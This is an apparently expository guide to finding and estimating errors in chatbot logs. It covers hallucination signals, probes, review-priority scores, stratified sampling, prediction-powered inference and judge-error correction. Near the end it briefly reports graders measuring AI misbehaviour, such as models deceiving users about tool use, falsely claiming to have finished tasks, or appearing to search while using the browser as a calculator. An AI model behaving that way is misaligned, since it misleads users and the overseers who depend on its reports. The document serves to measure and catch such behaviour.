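*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) found that in long answers, one fabricated claim makes the next more likely. In a model with 8 billion parameters, claims were unsupported 29% of the time after a supported claim and about half the time after an unsupported one. Semantic entropy was about 30% lower on the later fabrications than on the first, so the model appeared more confident in them. A reviewer who finds a false claim in a long answer should therefore check the claims after it, even if they show no warning signs.

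### The model's own confidence

A reviewer can also ask the model how likely its answer is to be right. *Position* (2026), a paper on making models' descriptions of themselves more consistent, reports that models are often overconfident and that reinforcement learning can make this worse. But in *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test with 200 multiple-choice questions, two leading models' stated confidence matched their results more closely than a human tester's did. Newer models were not always better than older ones.

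A chatbot's stated confidence doesn't have to be accurate to be useful for ranking turns, as long as it is lower for wrong answers. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra picked 100 open geometry conjectures that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and gave an estimate for each. On the 87 that remained after an audit, its estimates separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 71%.

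The checking rule, however, needs an actual probability. The reviewer can get one by grouping a random sample of earlier, checked turns by confidence score and counting the errors in each group. If 30 of 200 sampled turns with similar scores were wrong, *p* for a new turn with such a score is 15%, even if the score itself implies a different probability.

A reviewer can also estimate the model's confidence from the probabilities of its *tokens*, the words or pieces of words that it writes one at a time. The model gives every possible next token a probability. If it wrote the year 1963, and after "19" it gave "63" a probability of 55% and "67" a probability of 40%, then 1967 was almost as likely, even though the sentence expresses no doubt. A low average probability over a whole reply is weaker evidence of an error, because the model may only have had several ways to phrase the same thing,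 so it is more useful to look at the tokens in names and figures.

Another method is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true and read the probability of the token "true". This needs a second run of the model for each answer, and not every provider gives customers these probabilities.

### The model's internal activity

As a model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers for each token. A *probe* is a small classifier that reads these numbers. To build one, researchers collect answers they know to be right or wrong and find weights for the numbers that best separate the two groups. The probe can then score new answers with very little extra computation. It needs access to these internal numbers, so a company can't use one on a model it can only reach through another firm's servers. With that access, a reviewer can score old turns by running the same model over the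 logged text again.

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detection methods on 17 datasets. The table gives the range of AUROC across four open models for seven of the methods.

| Signal | Questions | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 62–68% | 54–66% | 54–61% |
| Repeated answers, tested for contradiction | 63–74% | 61–81% | 55–63% |
| Semantic entropy | 59–66% | 51–62% | 57–67% |
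| Token probabilities | 67–76% | 63–78% | 54–68% |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 68–77% | 76–82% | 62–77% |
| Probe trained on labelled answers (SAPLMA) | 74–81% | 75–83% | 60–73% |
| Probe trained without labels (CCS) | 54–62% | 65–73% | 54–63% |

Semantic entropy is now one of the weaker methods, though Li and colleagues computed only a coarse version, from five answers per question. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that it detects only some kinds of made-up content. Simpler signals, which need just one answer, often do better and use less compute.

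No signal was best in every test. Asking the model whether its answer was true worked well in maths, but for answers based on retrieved documents it scored only 54% to 57% on the two Qwen models, compared with 69% to 74% for token probabilities. The four models tested had 3 to 14 billion parameters, so the ranking may differ for the much larger models behind most chatbots. A reviewer should test two or three signals on turns that people have already checked before relying on any of them.

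Probes are also worse at detecting errors that a model repeats every time. Tan and colleagues improved detection by adding a probe on a second model that was given the first model's answer. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, this raised the AUROC on these errors from 79% to 87%.

The second model helped because it often didn't share the error. Qwen2.5-14B repeated a wrong answer every time on some questions, and Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same wrong answer on only 9.6% of them. Kim and colleagues found much more overlap between models, but they counted only questions that both models got wrong, while Tan and colleagues also counted those that the second model got right. A second model is therefore useful for finding suspicious turns, even though its agreement is weak evidence that an answer is right.

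### Contradictions and topics

When two claims in a conversation contradict each other, at least one is wrong, so a claim picked at random from the pair has at least a 50% chance of being wrong. Few other signals are this strong, and the reviewer needs only the log to find a contradiction. But the claims must be about the same thing. When ChatGPT named Baltimore for gun murders and Chicago for all homicides, both answers could have been right.

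*TRACER* (2026) describes a program that estimates the risk that an exchange between a user and an AI agent will break down. It combines how improbable the agent's words are with breaks in coherence and signals from the user's messages. The program worked best when it used the strongest single signal, because adding up all the signals diluted the few that mattered. A reviewer should therefore rank a long conversation by its most suspicious turn rather than by its average. Leaving out the user's side removed about 70% of the program's lead over the best competing method, so it would probably do less well when the user gives no feedback and their messages reveal less.

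Topic is the easiest signal to use. In the HalluHard tests, for example, GPT-5.2 with web search failed more often on research claims than on legal ones. A company can work out its own chatbot's failure rates by topic from earlier checks. But topics are broad, so a ranking based on topic alone would rank a routine question about a medicine the same as a dangerous one.

### What a 20% budget catches

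*Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) tested how many errors such signals bring to a reviewer's attention. Three open models, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, answered about 6,100 questions from FinQA, a question set that requires calculations from company filings. Wang had the models answer each question eight more times and called an answer confident if all eight repeats agreed with it. Depending on the model, 15% to 23% of the confident answers were wrong.

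The reviewer in this test can check 20% of all answers, starting with the most suspicious. The table shows the share of errors in that 20%. One probe reads the model's activity just before it answers, and the other during the answer.

| Model | Errors | Asking whether the answer is true | All output signals combined | Probe before the answer | Probe during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | All | 37% | 38% | 38% | 45% |
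| Qwen3-8B | Confident | 23% | 25% | 38% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | All | 36% | 38% | 33% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Confident | 7% | 11% | 30% | 26% |
| Gemma-2-9B | All | 32% | 38% | 39% | 44% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Confident | 22% | 22% | 34% | 33% |

The output signals caught 7% to 25% of confident errors, and the two probes caught 26% to 40%. Picking answers at random would have caught 20%. For Llama, the output signals did worse than random because most of the answers they selected for checking were low-confidence ones.

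The probe applied before the model began its answer did about as well on confident errors as the other probe. Much of what the probes detect is therefore probably the question's difficulty for the model rather than a particular mistake in the answer. The probes outperformed the output signals most on wrong calculations and wrong signs, such as reporting a fall in revenue as a rise.

In several cases the probes didn't help:

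- Over all of Llama's errors, the probes did no better than the combined output signals.
- On TAT-QA, a second set of financial questions, the gain was between 0 and 7 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 12.
- A probe trained on one set of questions and used on the other usually did worse than the output signals, so a company would have to train a new probe for each kind of task.
- The probes had no consistent lead on scale errors, where an answer is off by a factor such as ten or a hundred.

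Wang also trained a probe on a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights, and it still reached an AUROC of 62.5% from surface features of the text. That figure, rather than 50%, is the baseline for the 70% to 77% that the probes on trained weights scored on confident FinQA answers.

Even in the best result, the probe sent the reviewer only 45% of Qwen's wrong answers. About 30% of all Qwen's answers were wrong, so about 21% of the unreviewed answers would still be wrong. Wang tested only small models, with their reasoning mode off, and didn't compare the probes with a program that redoes the calculation, which might catch many of the same mistakes.

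### Ranking by what can be put right

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, propose a priority score close to the rule at the start of this section:

priority = *r* × *c* × *h* / *q*

Here *r* is the estimated risk that the answer is wrong, *c* is how correctable the error is, *h* is its impact and *q* is the cost of the review. (In the checking rule above, *c* was the cost.) Park and colleagues set the cost to 1 for every answer and assigned the other values by type of error:

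| Type of error | Correctability | Impact | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Reversed direction, such as "rose" for "fell" | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Unsupported addition | 0.42 | 2 | 0.84 |
| Wrong conclusion | 0.20 | 3 | 0.60 |
| Overstated scope | 0.09 | 2 | 0.18 |

With these values, an answer with a 50% risk of containing a wrong number gets a priority of 0.50, while one with a 90% risk of overstating its scope gets 0.16. Ranking by risk alone would put the second answer first.

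Park and colleagues tested the score on 720 answers about company reports and scientific claims. They had made half of the answers wrong on purpose. They used two measures, and lower is better on both. The *wrong-answer exposure ratio* is the share of wrong answers that nobody reviews. *Post-repair residual exposure* also counts a reviewed answer as exposed if the available evidence doesn't allow a definite correction.

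| Ranking, with 20% reviewed | Wrong answers not reviewed | Wrong answers not reviewed or not repairable |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 80.0% | 91.1% |
| Risk only | 60.5% | 88.1% |
| Priority score | 60.0% | 71.6% |

The near-tie in the middle column is of little use for comparing the two rankings, because the budget allowed only 144 reviews for 360 wrong answers. Even a perfect ranking would have missed 60% of them. Both rankings filled the queue almost entirely with wrong answers, but about 102 of those selected by priority score were repairable, compared with about 43 of those selected by risk.

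This result depends on correctability values that Park and colleagues chose by hand, without measuring how often reviewers can correct each type of error. The rules for what counts as repairable use the same error types, treating every wrong number as repairable and every overstated scope as unrepairable. When they raised the two assumptions behind correctability by 0.2 each, the advantage disappeared, with 88.8% still exposed compared with 88.1% for risk alone. When they shifted the assumptions at random by up to 0.3, the priority score did better in 84% of trials.

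The score can also leave more serious errors in place. Ranking by it caught nearly all the wrong numbers but none of the overstated scopes. Weighted by impact, 67% of the errors went unreviewed, compared with 55% under the risk ranking. A reviewer of chatbot logs should be wary of this, because a warning that a dose may be wrong can protect a child before anyone has worked out the right dose. The share of harm still avoidable is therefore a better factor in the score than correctability.

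### Sparing lawyers' time

Triage can also identify answers that people don't need to read. Enguehard and colleagues tried this with LeMAJ, a program in which a model judge splits an answer about a contract into statements. It marks each one as correct, incorrect or irrelevant and adds anything important that the answer left out. LeMAJ cleared an answer if it found no incorrect statements and scored its relevance at 0.80 or higher out of 1 for the company's own contracts, or 0.85 or higher for contracts from the public collection LegalBench. Lawyers would review the rest.

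LeMAJ cleared 270 of 870 answers about the company's own contracts and 51 of 150 from LegalBench. Over all nine types of contract, the estimated review time fell by 31%, from 107 hours to about 74. Enguehard and colleagues report savings of up to 50%, but that figure is for the type with the largest saving. Even 31% may be too high, because the estimate uses the same review time for every answer, and the cleared ones are probably easier to review.

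Some errors got through. Lawyers scored the cleared answers for correctness from 0 to 1, in steps of a quarter. The averages for the company's contracts ranged from 0.97 to 1.00, depending on the type. The average for the 51 LegalBench answers was 0.96, which could mean two completely wrong answers or about eight with a small fault each.

These averages should also be compared with a baseline. Typically, more than 90% of the answers were fully correct, so 51 answers picked at random would also have scored above 0.90. In a separate analysis of 212 mistakes by LeMAJ, 90 came from being too lenient about missing detail, which is a worrying fault in a program that decides which answers go unread. For contracts, the harm from one missed clause can outweigh the hours saved, so the reviewer should apply the checking rule to cleared answers as well, with *p* set to the share of earlier cleared answers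 that turned out to be wrong.

### An order of work

A reviewer can combine these methods in three steps. This example uses invented numbers for a company with 10,000 turns and 500 checks.

| Step | Turns to choose from | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Must-check topics | 150 | 150 |
| 2. Highest-ranked turns | 9,850 | 250 |
| 3. Random share of the rest | 9,600 | 100 |

**1. The reviewer should check every turn on a must-check topic, even if every signal is reassuring.** Must-check topics should be those where a single error can do serious and lasting harm, such as drug doses, suicide, legal deadlines and payments the chatbot reports having made. If the budget doesn't cover all these turns, the reviewer should narrow the topics or ask for more money rather than quietly skip the turns that look safe.

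Models can help find these turns, but they shouldn't be able to remove one from the list. In *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, Zhou and Li (2026) had models sort 300 patients' messages by how soon a clinician should respond. When two models agreed that a patient could manage at home, they were usually right, but they were right only about a quarter of the time when they agreed that a message needed urgent review. The four best models placed none of the 26 emergencies in the two least urgent groups, but with so few cases the true rate of such mistakes could be as high as 11%. Two researchers who weren't clinicians set the correct labels.

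**2. The reviewer ranks the other turns and checks from the top.** The reviewer estimates *p* from the topic and the signals that worked best on turns already checked, and raises it sharply if there is a contradiction. The reviewer can sort harm into a few broad bands, such as £1, £100 and £5,000, because finer guesses add little. The reviewer ranks the turns by *pdha*/*c* and stops checking when the money runs out or the next check would cost more than the harm it is likely to prevent. If the evidence for a turn no longer exists, the reviewer removes the turn from the ranking but keeps it in the records.

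**3. Check a random share of the rest.** Every remaining turn should be equally likely to be selected, including those that a model judge has cleared. The reviewer needs this random share to estimate how many errors the ranking missed. The reviewer should set aside money for it before starting step 1, because checking suspicious turns could otherwise use up the budget. The next section explains how large the share should be.

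For each check, the reviewer should record which step selected the turn and the turn's scores at the time. In this example, every turn in step 1 was certain to be checked, while each turn in step 3 had a 1 in 96 chance of selection, so dividing the total number of errors by the 500 checks would give a misleading error rate.

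## Estimating how many errors were missed

A reviewer who checks the most suspicious replies finds many errors, but can't tell from them how often the chatbot is wrong overall. Suppose a chatbot gives 100,000 replies in a month, and warning signals such as low confidence or a contradiction mark 5,000 of them as suspect.

| Group | Turns | Share wrong | Wrong turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected | 5,000 | 40% | 2,000 |
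| Not suspected | 95,000 | 2% | 1,900 |
| All | 100,000 | 3.9% | 3,900 |

A reviewer who checked all 5,000 suspected turns and found 2,000 errors might report an error rate of 40%, which is about ten times the true rate. Dividing the 2,000 errors by all 100,000 turns gives 2%, about half the true rate. The signals are good, since a suspected turn is 20 times as likely to be wrong as another turn, but the unsuspected group is 19 times as large and so contains almost half of the errors.

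Checking more suspected turns won't reveal errors in the unsuspected ones. If 5% of the unsuspected turns were wrong instead of 2%, checks of the suspected turns would give the same results, but the overall error rate would be 6.8%.

### Weighting the two groups

The reviewer therefore labels a random sample from each group, say 200 suspected turns and 300 others. Suppose 80 of the 200 and 6 of the 300 are wrong, which matches the true shares. Dividing the 86 errors by 500 gives 17.2%, because suspected turns make up 40% of the sample but only 5% of the traffic. To correct for this, the reviewer multiplies each group's error rate by the group's share of all turns:

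error rate = *W*₁*p*₁ + *W*₂*p*₂ = 0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 3.9%

Here *W* is a group's share of all turns and *p* is the share of its labelled turns that are wrong. With *n* labels in each group, the margin of error for a 95% interval is

1.96 × √(*W*₁²*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *W*₂²*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂)

This comes to 1.5 percentage points, so the interval runs from 2.4% to 5.4%. If the reviewer repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the resulting intervals should contain the true rate.

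Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the unsuspected group. Each of its 300 labelled turns stands for 317 turns, so one more error among them would raise the estimate by 0.32 points, compared with only 0.025 points for one more error among the 200 suspected turns.

Labelling mistakes in the unsuspected group have a large effect on the estimate for the same reason. If labellers wrongly marked 1% of its correct turns as errors, the estimate would rise by 0.9 points, to 4.8%. Rechecking the few turns labelled "wrong" in this group takes little work, but the reviewer should also recheck a random sample of those labelled "right", because rechecking only the "wrong" ones can lower the estimate but not raise it.

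Unsettled verdicts can add more uncertainty than sampling error does. If six of the 300 unsuspected turns are wrong and another 15 end as "not settled", the estimate ranges from 3.9% to 8.7%, before adding sampling error.

The formula also assumes that the labels are independent. Turns from the same conversation often share a mistake, so 300 turns from 60 conversations provide less information than 300 independent labels. The simplest solution is to sample at most one turn per conversation and weight the results to account for conversation length.

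### How many labels each group needs

The margin is smallest when the number of labels in each group is proportional to

*W* × √(*p*(1 − *p*))

The square root is the standard deviation of the labels, which measures how much they vary within the group. The product is 0.05 × 0.49 = 0.0245 for the suspected turns and 0.95 × 0.14 = 0.133 for the others. Dividing 500 labels in that ratio gives about 78 suspected turns and 422 others, and the margin falls from 1.5 to 1.4 points. With this ratio, 400 labels would give an estimate as precise as the one from the original 500.

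A suspected turn is 3.5 times as likely to be selected for labeling as an unsuspected one, because its label is harder to predict. But there are so many more unsuspected turns that most of the labels still go to them.

With this split, the reviewer would find fewer errors to correct, about 40 wrong turns instead of 86. A reviewer who wants both a good estimate and a long list of errors should budget for each separately.

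The best split depends on error rates the reviewer doesn't know yet, so the reviewer has to estimate them from earlier months or guess. A moderately bad guess does little harm. If the reviewer expected only 0.1% of unsuspected turns to be wrong, the rule would give 225 suspected turns and 275 others, and the margin would be 1.6 points.

However, a very lopsided split can produce a misleading estimate. With 450 suspected turns and 50 others, there is a 36% chance that the 50 contain no errors. The formula would then use an error rate of zero for the unsuspected group and give an overall rate of about 2.0%, plus or minus 0.2 points. This estimate is far below the true 3.9%, but its narrow margin makes it look precise.

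When a random sample of *n* turns contains no errors, a better upper limit for the group's error rate is roughly 3/*n*. For 50 turns that is 6%, so the 95,000 could include as many as 5,700 errors.

The same reasoning shows how many of a triage plan's checks should be random. In the last section's plan, 100 random checks represented 9,600 of the 10,000 turns, so each error found in them counts as 96 in the estimate. If 2% of those 9,600 turns are wrong, the margin of error for the overall error rate is 2.6 percentage points, which is too wide to be very useful.

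To estimate a group's error rate to within *m*, the reviewer needs about

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*²

labels. With *p* at 2%, a margin of 1 point takes about 750 labels and a margin of 1.5 points about 330. The 100 random checks are enough to reveal a serious problem, but a company that wants to publish an error rate should pay for several hundred.

### Giving every turn a known chance

The reviewer doesn't have to sort turns into two groups. A program can give each turn a *machine score* between 0 and 1, its estimate of the chance that the turn is wrong, and each turn can have its own chance of selection. The estimate then becomes

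error rate = (1/*N*) × Σ [*s* + *l* × (*y* − *s*)/*π*]

The sum runs over all *N* turns. For each turn, *s* is the machine score, *π* is the chance of selection, and *l* is 1 if the reviewer labelled the turn and 0 if not. The human label *y* is 1 for a wrong turn and 0 for a right one. Every turn contributes its machine score. A labelled turn also contributes its human label minus that score, with the result divided by the turn's chance of selection.

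Suppose the machine score is 1 for every suspected turn and 0 for every other turn. The scores add up to 5,000. With the original split of 200 and 300 labels, a suspected turn has a 1 in 25 chance of being selected, and any other turn has a 1 in 317 chance.

- The 120 suspected turns that turn out to be right each subtract 25, for a total of 3,000.
- The six other turns that turn out to be wrong each add about 317, for a total of 1,900.

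The estimate is 5,000 − 3,000 + 1,900 = 3,900 wrong turns, or 3.9%. It is right even though the scores were badly off, because the labels corrected them. Inaccurate scores make the estimate less precise but don't bias it, as long as the selection probabilities are correct.

This only works if every turn has some chance of selection. If the reviewer never labels unsuspected turns, nothing corrects their scores of 0, and the estimate drops to 2%. Very small chances also cause problems, because a single wrong turn selected with a 1 in 10,000 chance would add 10,000 errors to the estimate, or 10 percentage points.

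*Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires a minimum chance of selection above zero for its intervals to be valid. A reviewer can set this minimum by choosing part of the sample completely at random.

### Prediction-powered and active inference

*Prediction-powered inference* is the special case in which every turn has the same chance of selection. The reviewer takes the average machine score for all turns and adds the average difference between label and score in the labelled sample. A later version, PPI++, adjusts how much the scores count. In the form given by *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the estimate is

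average label in the sample + *λ* × (average score of all turns − average score in the sample)

With *λ* at 0, the reviewer ignores the scores. With *λ* at 1, they count in full.

In the example, a random sample of 500 turns should contain about 25 suspected ones. Suppose that by chance it contains 35, and 23 of the 500 turns are wrong. The labels alone give an error rate of 4.6%, which is too high because suspected turns make up 7% of the sample but only 5% of all turns. With *λ* at 1, the reviewer subtracts the full 2-point difference and gets 2.6%, which is too low. The best value of *λ* here is 0.38, the difference between the error rates of suspected and other turns. It gives 3.8%, close to the true 3.9%.

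*Active statistical inference* also varies the chances of selection, so that people label more of the turns on which the machine is likely to be far off. *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation* (Sfyraki and Wang, 2026) credits the method to Zrnic and Candès (2024). Ideally, a turn's chance of selection is proportional to the typical gap between its score and its label. If the scores in the example were 0.4 for suspected turns and 0.02 for the others, this rule would give the same split as before, 78 and 422.

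The table compares the margins for 500 labels, assuming that the reviewer already knows the best weights and split.

| Method | Margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Random sample, labels only | 1.7 |
| Random sample, suspicion flags counted in full (*λ* = 1) | 1.9 |
| Random sample, suspicion flags with the best weight (*λ* = 0.38) | 1.5 |
| 25 suspected turns and 475 others, weighted by group | 1.5 |
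| 200 suspected turns and 300 others, weighted by group | 1.5 |
| 78 suspected turns and 422 others, weighted by group | 1.4 |

Giving the flags full weight is worse than ignoring them, because a flag of 1 greatly overstates the chance that a suspected turn is wrong. With the best weight, prediction-powered inference does as well as sampling suspected and unsuspected turns in proportion to their numbers. Both methods correct for a sample with too many or too few suspected turns, so combining them would add almost nothing.

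### Is the extra machinery worth it?

In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (October 2026), Liu, Zou and colleagues tested how much each refinement adds. They used three collections of human preferences between chatbot answers, and the answers of 19 question-answering systems to 1,000 questions each. People had already labelled all the data, so the researchers could hide the labels, reveal only those a method asked for, and compare the method's estimate with the true average.

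They began by sorting the answers into ten bins by machine score, sampling each bin in proportion to its size and weighting the results. The bins alone reduced the squared error considerably. Without them, it was 7% to 62% higher on the preference data and nearly three times as high for one of the question-answering systems.

After binning, the best possible linear correction with machine scores reduced the squared error by only another 1.00% to 5.27%, because binning had already captured most of the information in the scores. That range overstates what a reviewer could gain, since Liu and colleagues calculated the correction from the complete human labels. Without bins, similar corrections reduced the squared error by about 4% to 38% on the preference data.

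Unequal allocation had a larger effect. When Liu and colleagues gave more labels to bins where the machine seemed less certain, the squared error fell for 13 of the 19 systems and rose for the other six. The changes ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase.

In one of the worst cases, the machine rated the answers in its top bin as almost certain to be supported by their sources, so the rule cut the number of labels for that bin from 25 to five. People found that only 77% of those answers were supported. A chatbot reviewer risks the same mistake by labelling very few of the turns that a judge has cleared with high confidence.

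Another approach is to label a small pilot sample first and use it to decide where the remaining labels should go. One version averaged the split suggested by the pilot with the split based on machine scores. This reduced the squared error for 17 of the 19 systems, compared with using the scores alone. But its 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time, depending on the system. When the split came entirely from the pilot, the intervals contained the true value 75% to 91% of the time.

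These intervals fail because the pilot results affect how many more labels each bin gets, and therefore how much the pilot labels count in the final average. The ordinary formula for the margin of error does not account for this. A reviewer who wants a trustworthy interval should decide how to divide the labels among the bins before seeing any of them, or use a formula designed for a two-stage sample.

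There is also evidence in favour of the more elaborate methods. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, calculate how many items to score by machine and how many to send to an expensive rater. If every scored item has the same chance of a label, the best share to label is

√((*c*/*C*) × *E*/(*V* − *E*))

where *c* is the cost of a score, *C* the cost of a label, *V* the variance of the labels and *E* the average squared difference between score and label. If the formula gives more than 1, or *E* is at least as large as *V*, the reviewer should skip the scores and pay for labels only.

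Suppose a label in the 100,000-turn example costs £5 and a score costs half a penny, with scores of 0.4 and 0.02 as before. The formula gives 6.7% as the share of scored turns to label. A budget of £2,500 would pay for scoring about 7,400 turns and labelling about 490 of them, with a margin of 1.6 points. Scoring all 100,000 turns would cost £500 and leave money for only 400 labels, with a margin of 1.7 points, no better than spending everything on labels. If the company already has the scores from triage, they cost nothing extra and it should use them all.

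On comparisons of GPT-4 with Claude 2.1, the active version of this method needed about 40% of the budget that labels alone required for the same precision. On a subset of the easiest and hardest cases, it needed about 50%. But Angelopoulos and colleagues had taken the settings from comparisons of other models, and the expensive rater was a model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, rather than a person. The gains were smaller when they had to learn the settings from 200 labels. On a set with real human labels, varying each case's chance of selection was little better than using a fixed rate.

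Brawand and colleagues extend the method to several judges. Their program determines which judges to pay for on each item, how to combine their scores and which items need a human label. In 47 combinations of data, prices and budgets, its intervals were on average about 20% narrower than those from labels alone. Earlier active inference with a single judge narrowed them by 12.8% at best. Making an interval 20% narrower by labelling alone would take about 56% more labels.

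Some of that gain comes from better use of a single judge, since a version of the program limited to one judge achieved 14.9%. The comparison also doesn't count the labelled examples needed to set up the program. Only one of the four datasets concerned text written by AI. It contained health record summaries, and the researchers had created the mismatches by altering the records.

Much of the apparent conflict arises because most of these gains are measured against a plain random sample, while Liu and colleagues use binning as the baseline. In their data, one active method beat a version of itself with equal selection chances for 18 of the 19 systems, but beat simple binning for only four. Sfyraki and Wang also found that equal chances gave intervals about as narrow as a mixture of equal and uncertainty-based chances, and sometimes slightly narrower.

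A reviewer making a first estimate should therefore sort the turns into a few bins by score, label turns from each bin in proportion to its size, and weight the results. The bins shouldn't be too narrow for the number of labels available. In one test, Liu and colleagues spread 100 labels over 40 bins, and 30 of the bins received only two labels each. Using half as many bins per group gave a better estimate. The more elaborate methods make sense for a company that repeats the estimate every month and can test them on its old labels.

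### Correcting for a checker's known mistakes

A company may instead run an automatic checker on every turn and correct the result for the checker's mistakes. If *o* is the share of turns the checker marks as wrong, *k* its catch rate and *f* its false-alarm rate, then

*o* = *k* × error rate + *f* × (1 − error rate)

and therefore

error rate = (*o* − *f*)/(*k* − *f*)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends using it with a confidence interval whenever a model judge measures accuracy. As *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes, the checker has to be better than guessing, so *k* must be larger than *f*.

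Suppose the checker, like the check for claims described earlier, catches 85% of wrong turns and wrongly flags 7% of right ones. In the 100,000-turn example, it flags 3,315 of the 3,900 wrong turns and 6,727 of the 96,100 right ones. That makes 10,042 flagged turns, or 10.04% of the total. The correction gives (0.1004 − 0.07)/(0.85 − 0.07) = 3.9%, which is the true error rate.

When errors are rare, the result is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If the reviewer assumed a false-alarm rate of 5% instead of 7%, the corrected error rate would be 6.3%. At 9% it would be 1.4%, and at 11% it would be below zero. Measuring the false-alarm rate to within 2 points takes about 625 turns known to be right. For a single estimate, labeling 500 turns directly is better because it gives a margin of 1.5 points or less and doesn't rely on the checker's error rates.

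Impossible results do occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to chatbots that recommend products, films and places. For films, it used only three labelled examples to estimate how well the judge recognised recommendations missing from the catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

The same judge also made mistakes on 2% of the film items but 22% of the Amazon products. Catch and false-alarm rates measured on one kind of turn may be wrong for another, so a reviewer should measure them separately for suspected and unsuspected turns.

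The interval has to allow for uncertainty in the checker's two rates as well as in the share it flags. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows one way to do this. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments from different reviews made a similar point. On 164 pairs with known answers, it correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar pairs. The researchers then recalculated the corrected share 10,000 times, each time redrawing the papers and both of the judge's rates, and reported the range containing the middle 95% of results. A reviewer of chatbot logs can do the same by redrawing whole conversations, which also allows for mistakes shared by turns in the same conversation.

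A checker that misses most errors gives no reassurance when it flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied AI agents that handled customers' transactions and found that a model judge recognised only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. If a judge caught 20% of wrong turns, raised no false alarms and flagged 1% of all turns, 5% of turns would be wrong. If it flagged none, the true error rate could still be well above zero, and measuring it would require independent labels. However, the paper's 20% is a share of failure patterns, so correcting an error rate for turns requires a catch rate measured on turns.

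The correction's main advantage is that a company can reuse the checker's two rates from month to month, as long as they stay the same. A new chatbot model can change them, as it did for the Center for AI Safety's judge of freelance work. Readers can't apply the correction to OpenAI's August 2025 figures for ChatGPT, because the company published how often people agreed with its grader but not the grader's catch rate or false-alarm rate.

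### Flagged conversations and replayed traffic

The choice of turns matters just as much when a company builds a test set for a new model. OpenAI has used two very different kinds.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) tests factual accuracy on ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had reported factual errors. A grader records whether the new model makes any error and whether it repeats the one the user reported. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the reported ones much less often. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the same kind of test.

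These conversations are like the 5,000 suspected turns, since OpenAI chose them because something had gone wrong. In the card for GPT-6 Astra, the company warns that it expects their error rates to be much higher than in production. Weighting can't correct these rates, because conversations that nobody reported had no chance of selection. The set is still useful for checking whether a new model repeats old mistakes, but it mostly covers mistakes that users can notice.

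The other method is to replay ordinary traffic, which OpenAI calls *deployment simulation*. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues choose user messages at random from recent conversations, keep each conversation up to and including that message, and have the new model write the next reply. Model graders then count how often the replies contain each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After the release, the same graders count the same kinds of misbehaviour in real traffic.

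Every eligible turn has the same chance of selection, so the replay needs no weights. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the replay correctly predicted whether it rose or fell in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's sets of deliberately difficult prompts did so in seven of the same 13.

The predicted rates were less reliable. For GPT-5.4, the replay's predictions were not clearly more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The largest error was in predicting how often the model would use the browser as a calculator while appearing to search the web. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test environment and the real product, which better engineering could reduce.

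For GPT-5.6, OpenAI measured this source of error separately by replaying GPT-5.5 on its own traffic and comparing the results with what GPT-5.5 had done. The median error was a factor of 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, and 1.2 for disallowed content.

If the true rate is 3.9%, an estimate that is off by a factor of 1.5 would be either 2.6% or 5.9%, and half of the categories had larger errors than that. The factor of 1.5 also leaves out any change in what users ask after a new model comes out, so it isn't the full error of a forecast.

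The replay can't show whether the graders are right, because the same graders judge both the simulated and the real replies. A grader that misses half of all false reports would miss half in both sets, and the two rates would still match. A company still needs people to label a random sample of the replayed turns, including turns the graders passed.

OpenAI also left out some conversations, including those with users who don't let it use their data to improve models. For the study by Williams and colleagues, it also excluded conversations with attached files, so the results may not apply to questions about uploaded documents.

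Researchers without access to a company's logs can replay public conversations instead. When Williams and colleagues did this with WildChat, their predicted rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent ChatGPT traffic.

Williams and colleagues point out that a disaster that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a replay of one million. They suggest sampling more of the conversations where such a failure is more likely, then correcting for the skewed selection. The weighting is the same as for suspected turns, so if a risky conversation is 50 times as likely to be selected as an ordinary one, each failure found in it counts one-fiftieth as much.
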